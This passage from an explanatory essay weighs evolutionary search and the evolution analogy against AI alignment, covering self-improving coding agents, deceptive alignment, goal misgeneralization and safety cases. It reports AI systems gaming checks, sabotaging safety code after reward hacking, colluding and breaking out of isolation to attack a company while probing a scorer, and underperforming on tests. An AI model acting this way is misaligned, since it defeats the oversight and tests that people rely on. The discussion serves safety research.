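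In a smaller experiment, they also tried to reduce *hallucination*, here an agent's false claims to have used a tool, but one agent got a perfect score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem. This resembles the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers. The archive keeps every version of the code, so people could trace the change responsible, but someone still had to look for it.

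### From Darwin to Huxley

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at programming is also better at improving itself. This isn't necessarily true, just as a good athlete may be a bad coach. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. That is closer to what a self-improving system needs, but it takes longer to measure.

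*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a different limit. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's test results into a proposal for its next feature. A hyperagent can edit this procedure too, so it can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does its tasks. The purpose is to extend self-improvement beyond programming, where skill at the task is closely related to skill at rewriting oneself.

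Other successors report higher scores. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), one group solved 34 (56.7%) and another 47 (78.3%) of the same 60 SWE-bench problems. But the groups used different language models, and a stronger model can raise the score even if the evolutionary method is no better. With only 60 problems, chance could also easily move a score by about six percentage points. The results show that the method works in several laboratories, but they are weak evidence of which version is best.

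Some newer systems try to make the score harder to game. AIDE², described in the same paper, accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. This may keep the tests from going out of date, but someone then needs a way to tell whether the evaluators are getting better.

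### Evolving the weights

All these systems evolve code around a fixed neural network. A different line of research mutates the network itself. *Evolution strategies* are a family of methods that do this without calculating any derivatives:

1. The computer makes several copies of the network and adds a little random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Each copy attempts the task and gets a score.
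3. The computer rescales the scores so that an average copy gets zero and a better one gets a positive number.
4. It moves the original parameters towards the noise of the good copies and away from that of the bad ones.

In symbols, if ε_i is the noise added to copy i, z_i is its rescaled score, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step,

change in parameters = α × (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + ... + z_Nε_N)/N.

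For example, four copies of a network might have noise of +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01 added to one parameter. If the copies score 60, 50, 58 and 48, those scores rescale to about 1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and −1.18. Multiplying each copy's noise by its rescaled score and averaging the results gives about +0.01, so the parameter goes up, because the copies in which it was higher did better. The same four scores determine the change in every other parameter, so most of the movement in a network with a billion parameters will be noise, which makes the method look hopeless at that scale.

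Most researchers therefore assumed that evolution strategies could not work at that size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of them to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters, and presents the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning for the last stage of training. The most likely explanation is that a pretrained model is already close to doing what the trainer wants, and many different changes to its parameters would get it there. If so, the method depends on the earlier gradient descent, and its success doesn't show that evolution could have produced the model from scratch.

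Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies both try variations and reward what works. Reinforcement learning varies the words in an answer, so it needs a way to assign credit to each word. Evolution strategies avoid this by varying the model's parameters and scoring each copy's behaviour as a whole, which can help when the reward depends on how several answers fit together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train models to judge whether they know something. The score is based on comparing a model's answer to a question with its separate statement about whether it can answer, which is awkward to do with ordinary gradient training on single examples.

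Evolution strategies also need only forward passes. By the count used earlier, a forward pass takes a third as much computing as a forward and a backward pass together, though this advantage disappears if the method needs many more copies. Skipping the backward pass also saves memory, because the computer doesn't have to store what that pass would use. *ESSAM* (2026) develops a version of evolution strategies to save memory and applies it to mathematical reasoning. It also mentions an earlier attempt to train a transformer with a genetic algorithm, which usually did worse than a standard gradient method. Evolution strategies seem useful for adjusting a finished model, but gradient descent still seems to be the way to make one.

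### What the language model contributes

AlphaEvolve's success supports the economy claim at least as much as it supports the case for evolution, as it is often taken to do, because the mutations are no longer blind. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve uses better models, gives them more background information, and needs only thousands. By the measure used for Levin search, a factor of a thousand would be worth about ten bits of knowledge. The comparison is rough, since the two systems worked on different problems and each proposal from a large model takes more computation. Still, both this comparison and the experiment with a small model came out as a defender of the economy claim would expect.

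The search takes less work because the model learned programming and mathematics from people's writing. So knowledge can shorten a search even when the people running it don't have that knowledge, or don't know how the machine applies it. Yudkowsky's version of the economy claim, in which the builder gains insight first and then builds, doesn't describe this case.

People also contribute by deciding how answers are scored. AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can score the answers, which excludes anything that needs a laboratory experiment, unless someone can simulate it. Even in mathematics, the scoring rules can be difficult to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They noticed many requirements only when a result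 violated them. The outside mathematicians who suggested most of the open problems in the original work also advised on how to present them to the system. All this takes a lot of human work that is easy to overlook. For general intelligence, nobody has scoring rules, which was Clune's reason for turning to open-ended search.

Evolved code is easier to inspect than an evolved circuit or a set of weights. An engineer can read the data-centre formula and work out what it will do with a new job, which is mechanistic understanding by the standard used here. Google's engineers checked evolved changes to chips and critical software before using them.

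Longer programs are harder to understand. The one that found the 48-step multiplication method randomly replaces some values in the solutions it is working on. The language model that wrote this change added a comment that its purpose was to encourage exploration, but the comment isn't evidence that this is why the program succeeded. Testing that would require removing the change and running the program again. Evolved coding agents are harder still to understand, because their readable code calls a language model that nobody can read. Inspecting the code shows which tools the model has and when it uses them, but not what the model will output.

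### Creativity and control

Open-ended search raises safety problems of its own, because people value it for producing things they did not foresee. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can control such a search predictably without losing its creativity. A rule strict enough to exclude every dangerous result might also exclude most of the interesting ones.

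*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that a restriction that is sufficient one month may be useless the next, because the agents acquire new skills and the environment changes with them. People therefore have to keep revising the restrictions. They also have no fixed objective against which to judge whether the system is still doing what they want. When many agents interact, they may settle into harmful behaviour that none had an individual incentive to seek.

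Clune had already raised several concerns about his own proposal. He thought the most serious was that an AI-GA is meant to be a runaway process. It might achieve little for years and then, with one more ingredient, suddenly produce something very capable. The scientist responsible might not know until afterwards. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs. He also feared that agents who evolve by competing would become violent or deceptive if that helped them win, and that some organisations would use such competition anyway if it seemed the fastest route. The agents might also be able to suffer, as animals did throughout natural evolution.

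Clune expected an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) to produce a large black box, and thought building AI piece by piece was probably safer. But he added that ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter. Language models have since proved hard to understand too.

Clune still recommended the research because he thought that technology usually does more good than harm, that society is better off knowing about the risks, and that if this is the fastest path to general AI, somebody will take it. The last argument is the weakest, because it may justify a warning, but Clune also urged researchers to move into the field, which would make the outcome he feared arrive sooner. He did ask them to do safety research as well, and admitted that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish.

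Zhang and colleagues gave a more practical answer for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran every agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of a computer, with a time limit, and let it change only its own code. They recorded every modification and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also suggested including safety in the score, so that the agents would evolve to be safer, and giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can stop the rest.

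These are sensible precautions for an agent that learns to edit files more precisely. But the hallucination experiment included something like safety in the score, and one agent responded by defeating the measurement. An evaluator that the agents cannot edit would block that trick, but not every way of earning an undeserved high score. Zhang and colleagues also wrote that their work stayed within safe bounds partly because the best language models of the time were still limited. That was a fair description of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this safeguard weakens as more capable models replace it.

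## Human goals and natural selection: whether a mind found by search can be controlled

Human evolution refutes the necessity claim, but it is also the starting point of the best-known argument for the control claim. Natural selection produced human minds without anyone understanding them, and humans don't want what it selected for. The argument concludes that people who build AI by a similar search should expect its goals to differ from what they trained it to do.

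Natural selection favours genes according to their *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies that reach later generations, either through an animal's own children or through relatives who carry the same genes. Your sister shares about half of your genes. Suppose you give up having one child so that she can raise three extra ones. Counted in children of your own, the balance is

0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5,

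so genes that incline people to make such sacrifices would spread. Hardly anyone plans a family this way. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why people have no instinctive revulsion for condoms. The brain doesn't check whether sex could produce a child before making it pleasurable. For most of human history such a check would have made little difference, because people who wanted sex usually had children. Reliable contraception separated the two, and many people chose the pleasure without the children.

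One objection is that humans are doing very well by evolution's measure, since there are over eight billion of us and many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people have accepted every technology that offered them more of what they like at the expense of their genes. They expect that people would also give up DNA altogether for longer and healthier lives, if anyone could offer that. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* has a clearer test, in which someone offers to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who really valued genetic fitness would be delighted by the offer.

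This is a convincing case that people don't value fitness for its own sake. But most parents love their children, so human wants are still related to fitness.

### Training objectives and learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this problem. A training process such as gradient descent searches for a network that scores well on a *training objective*. If the task is hard enough, the network it finds may itself perform a search, comparing possible actions and picking the one that does best by a standard represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal standard a *mesa-objective*, or in plainer words a *learned goal*. In human evolution, fitness is the training objective and the person is the mesa-optimiser.

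They distinguish two ways to get a system that wants the wrong thing:

- *Outer alignment* fails if the training objective isn't what people want. Sims scored average speed when he wanted walking, and got creatures that fell over.
- *Inner alignment* fails if the training objective is right but the system has learned a different goal that happened to earn a good score.

A failure of inner alignment may not show up in training. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they get the same score, and only the inductive biases of the learning method determine which one the system acquires. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system knows that it is being trained and cares about what happens afterwards. It might then behave well to avoid being changed, and stop behaving well once that is no longer a risk.

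Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing in their book that something like this will almost certainly happen. Hanson summarises their reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). If you know that natural selection or training produced a mind, you still know little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Someone who knew only that our ancestors needed energy from food would hardly have predicted ice cream, let alone sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Similarly, nobody can tell what today's AIs, or their successors, will want once they are far more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, in a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

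The conclusion doesn't follow from a gap alone, because an AI might acquire goals that are slightly wrong but still leave room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a little kindness would not be enough. They argue that if AIs care about friendliness as people care about genetic fitness, they will eventually invent the equivalent of birth control, something that satisfies their version of friendliness but that people would find pointless or horrible. This argument depends on how closely evolution resembles training.

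### What natural selection adjusts

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution isn't a person and has no goals that people could have betrayed. This does little to weaken the comparison, since a scoring rule can take the place of a goal, as it does in gradient descent. But the objection does point to a real difference, because the traits that raise fitness change with the climate, the predators and the neighbours, while a developer can keep the scoring rule fixed throughout training.

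Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a more detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution works on two levels:

1. Animals are born with brains whose learning rules and built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, depend on their genes.
2. Each animal learns throughout its life, and this learning shapes what it wants.
3. The animals die, and everything they have learned is lost unless others have copied it.
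4. The genes of the animals that left the most offspring become slightly more common.

Natural selection affects what people want only indirectly. It changes genes, which influence the learning process that produces those wants. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that produce an AI's behaviour. Pope thinks that people who want to know how training shapes values should study how individual humans learn from rewards during their lives, rather than evolution.

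The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. Pope used the same two levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. He calculated that a brain making a conservative two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Once people could pass on knowledge, they could use learning that had previously been lost when each person died. Developers don't discard the results of a billion learning steps, so Pope sees no similar store of lost learning for an AI to start using. He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for instance if AIs do AI research, but by a different process.

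He also denies that contraception is an example of a mind behaving differently after training. He counts ancestral and modern people as separate training runs, because each brain learns from its own surroundings. This is less persuasive, because the American women who started taking the Pill in 1960 had grown up without it. They had learned in one set of circumstances and got the new option as adults. Pope could reply that the Pill only helped them get what they already wanted. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same of an AI, which might want the wrong thing throughout its training and get the chance to pursue it only later.

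Pope's best point is that our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it, and natural selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed much the same difference between evolution and AI training. Early humans couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed, so a brain devoted to fitness would have needed an inborn model of it, which would have taken many genes to specify. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about honesty and human welfare during pretraining. Its developers can then try to attach its later behaviour to concepts it already has, which evolution couldn't do, though having a concept doesn't mean valuing it.

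### The replies to Pope

Pope concluded that people who understand why humans made their leap, and see that the cause doesn't apply to AI, shouldn't cite evolution at all when forecasting AI's development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent, because precedents always differ from the case at hand in some mechanism. That seems right. Evolution can still show that a search may select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, even if we can learn little from it about how often this happens or how large the gap will be.

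Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, starts from the size of the genome, which has about 3 billion DNA bases at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. A language model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. Our ancestors did better if they seemed honest and friendly. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so natural selection made some people seem like good friends by the simpler method of making them good friends. A language model can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent relies less on such shortcuts. Just as a model can imitate a drunk without being drunk, it can learn to predict what a loyal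 friend would say without becoming loyal.

This could explain why sincerity might have been easy for evolution to produce. But a good deal of evidence also suggests that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions when several fit the data, and "be honest" is simpler than "be honest except when nobody can check". The simpler rule has an advantage if developers reward only honest answers, but it may not if they sometimes reward convincing lies by mistake.

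The supplement also weakens the argument it is meant to support. If human kindness depended on a small genome, life in tribes and other details that nobody has fully worked out, so did human indifference to fitness. The example then gives little reason to be confident about what gradient descent will produce, good or bad. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book's arguments aren't rooted in evidence. This seems a fair criticism of the book's confidence, but a gap is still possible, and a developer may need a stronger assurance than "we don't know".

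### Who designs the learner?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, had a different reason to reject evolution as a model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he divided it into three assumptions about how people will build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI:

- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner one.
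- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, while people look at the result and wonder what it is doing.
- The inner algorithm is the finished intelligence and can think without the outer one, just as people can answer a question without first evolving for a few generations.

Byrnes expected at most two of these to hold. People invented every important learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes's explanation was that automated search is good at finding things that take little compute to run and are horribly complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run, so a search can't test many of them, and people can work out the few general principles such an algorithm relies on. He therefore expected engineers to write the learning algorithm and let it keep learning while it worked. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place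 of evolution, their code corresponds to the genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained system to an adult.

Language models have turned out closer to the picture Byrnes rejected than he expected. People designed the transformer and its training, but gradient descent found the trained model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Byrnes knew that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do something like this, but he doubted that such learning would be enough for general intelligence.

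His comparison wouldn't remove the control problem, and he wrote that there are very difficult problems of inner alignment either way. The gap would be between the rewards built into a brain and what the adult who grows up with them wants. People don't simply maximise those rewards. A man offered a button that would give him the greatest possible pleasure for life but kill his daughter would probably refuse to press it. Still, his love for her grew partly out of thousands of rewarding hours with her, so others can recognise how his values relate to his training. If the comparison holds, an AI's goals may be imperfect, but they should be easier to predict from its training than the human taste for sucralose was from the needs of early mammals.

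### Dogs and tame foxes

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano compared AI training to selective breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas no one directed natural selection. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely keep those traits across the present range of human abilities. He also thought the breeding might keep working until humans were far beyond that range, if the smartest of the friendly ones continued it carefully.

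In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began a real experiment of this kind, breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia. Experimenters offered each pup food and tried to stroke it, and they let only the tamest animals mate. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by the time she wrote.

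The arithmetic of breeding doesn't mention the brain:

R = h² × S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents score above the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit from their parents, and R is the improvement in the next generation. If the chosen foxes score 10 points above average for tameness and h² is 0.35, their pups will average 3.5 points more than the previous generation. To get this improvement, the breeder only needs a way to measure tameness.

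*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the same case with dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders choose the surroundings and the selection rule, as developers choose training data and rewards. Gradient descent should work better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a lucky combination of genes.

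Breeding is a good counterexample to the strict control claim, because people reliably steered animal minds they did not understand. It also shows some of the limits of that control, because breeders get changes they never selected for. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces, for example, produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears and patchy coats, although later researchers found that some of these traits already existed on the Canadian fur farms where their ancestors had lived. Breeders can tolerate unwanted changes or breed them out if they notice them in time.

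The comparison is weakest for a mind more capable than the breeder. A fox can't work out that the man with the food is deciding whether it will have pups, so its behaviour during the test is a fair sample of its behaviour in general. A more intelligent animal might work this out and behave well only during the test. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested, without any intelligence. If a fox bites someone, the injury is minor and the breeder can leave that fox out of the next generation, but someone who finds out too late that a very capable AI has the wrong goals may not get another attempt. The essay about dogs adds that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might love human company and still replace us with better owners. It would have the goals its breeders selected for, but those goals would turn out not to be what they wanted in something that powerful.

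### Coins, keys and cheating at tests

Experiments on AI systems are better evidence than any of these comparisons. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to play CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the networks still avoided the obstacles skilfully but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

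In another game, networks earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every one helped earn rewards. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the networks kept collecting keys they could not use. This is a closer parallel to the human taste for sugar, since the networks kept pursuing something that had been useful only as a means, even after it stopped being useful.

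Nothing in training showed the networks which goal their trainers intended, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. This supports the critics of the evolution analogy, because developers can create situations in which two goals require different behavior and correct the system there, whereas natural selection never set up situations in which sex didn't lead to children in order to correct people. But developers must first think of how the goals might differ. It is easy to see that a coin isn't a wall, but much harder to list every way in which "help the user" might differ from "make the user feel helped".

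Training a large language model on one bad behaviour can teach it others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave people. When the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, the hostility did not appear, although the code was the same.

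MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025):

1. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to end the program early with a signal that normally means success.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked.
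3. They tested it for other kinds of misconduct.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of cases. Ordinary training for good behaviour made it act well in conversations similar to that training, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

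The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to act like a rule-breaker only when it goes against the model's instructions.

The experiment made cheating easy, so it can't show how often such effects occur in normal training, but it does make both sides' positions more precise. The researchers found a remedy by trial and error, without tracing the mechanism, much as a breeder might. However, a sentence in a prompt determined whether the model would sabotage safety research, and few people would have predicted this from the rewards, which were the same in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the relation between training and goals isn't simple. It is also less alien than the evolution analogy makes it seem,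 since people are familiar with the idea that getting used to small dishonesties can lead to larger ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were being tested on their hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

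Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and the attack made no sense as a way to do the assigned task honestly. It makes more sense for systems that have learned to attend to how they are scored. This bears on the claim in the essay about dogs that trained AIs learn habits suited to their training and don't pursue reward as such. The agents came uncomfortably close to pursuing the score, but studying the scorer may itself be a habit that was often rewarded in training, like collecting keys. METR inferred what the agents appeared to be trying to do from their reasoning and messages, which can't settle which description is correct, though the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

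### Control without full understanding

Developers can't wait for a complete explanation of their models, so they train them towards the behaviour they want, test them, restrict what they can access and monitor what they do. A *safety case* brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power stations have long had to provide one. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). A safety case would have to state the reasons for that confidence so that others could check them for mistakes.

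Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer might use:

- The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Measures such as isolation and monitoring would stop it.
- It could cause one, but it can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy judge it to be safe.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm doesn't depend on its goals, but it becomes harder to make as models become more capable. Isolation and monitoring can be designed for a system that might be hostile, but they can fail, as they did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation from one another. Developers then have to rely more on trusting the model, and the evidence that it can be trusted comes mostly from tests.

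Tests can provide strong evidence if they are a fair sample. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p. The chance that it behaves well in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below

3/10,000 = 0.03%.

With ten million conversations a day, this would still allow up to 3,000 failures daily, which may be acceptable if they are rude replies but not if they are attacks on other companies. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If it can tell when it is being tested, even ten million clean tests may be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that a blackmail scenario was fictional, and GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations when testers told it to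 avoid detection. Neither case proves that a model has hidden a harmful goal of its own, but both weaken the case for trusting a clean result.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and check the model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed the difference. They can also release models in small steps, so that each one provides evidence about the next. Christiano's hopes for careful breeding and Pope's optimism both depend on something like this. Pope compared eight methods for studying or shaping models' behaviour with eleven recent technical advances, such as better ways to choose a network's size, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. That is reasonable evidence that a good method usually keeps working after an ordinary upgrade. But none of those advances was a model gaining the ability to recognise a test, and after a change of that kind, the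 good behaviour of earlier models is much weaker evidence about how the next one will behave.
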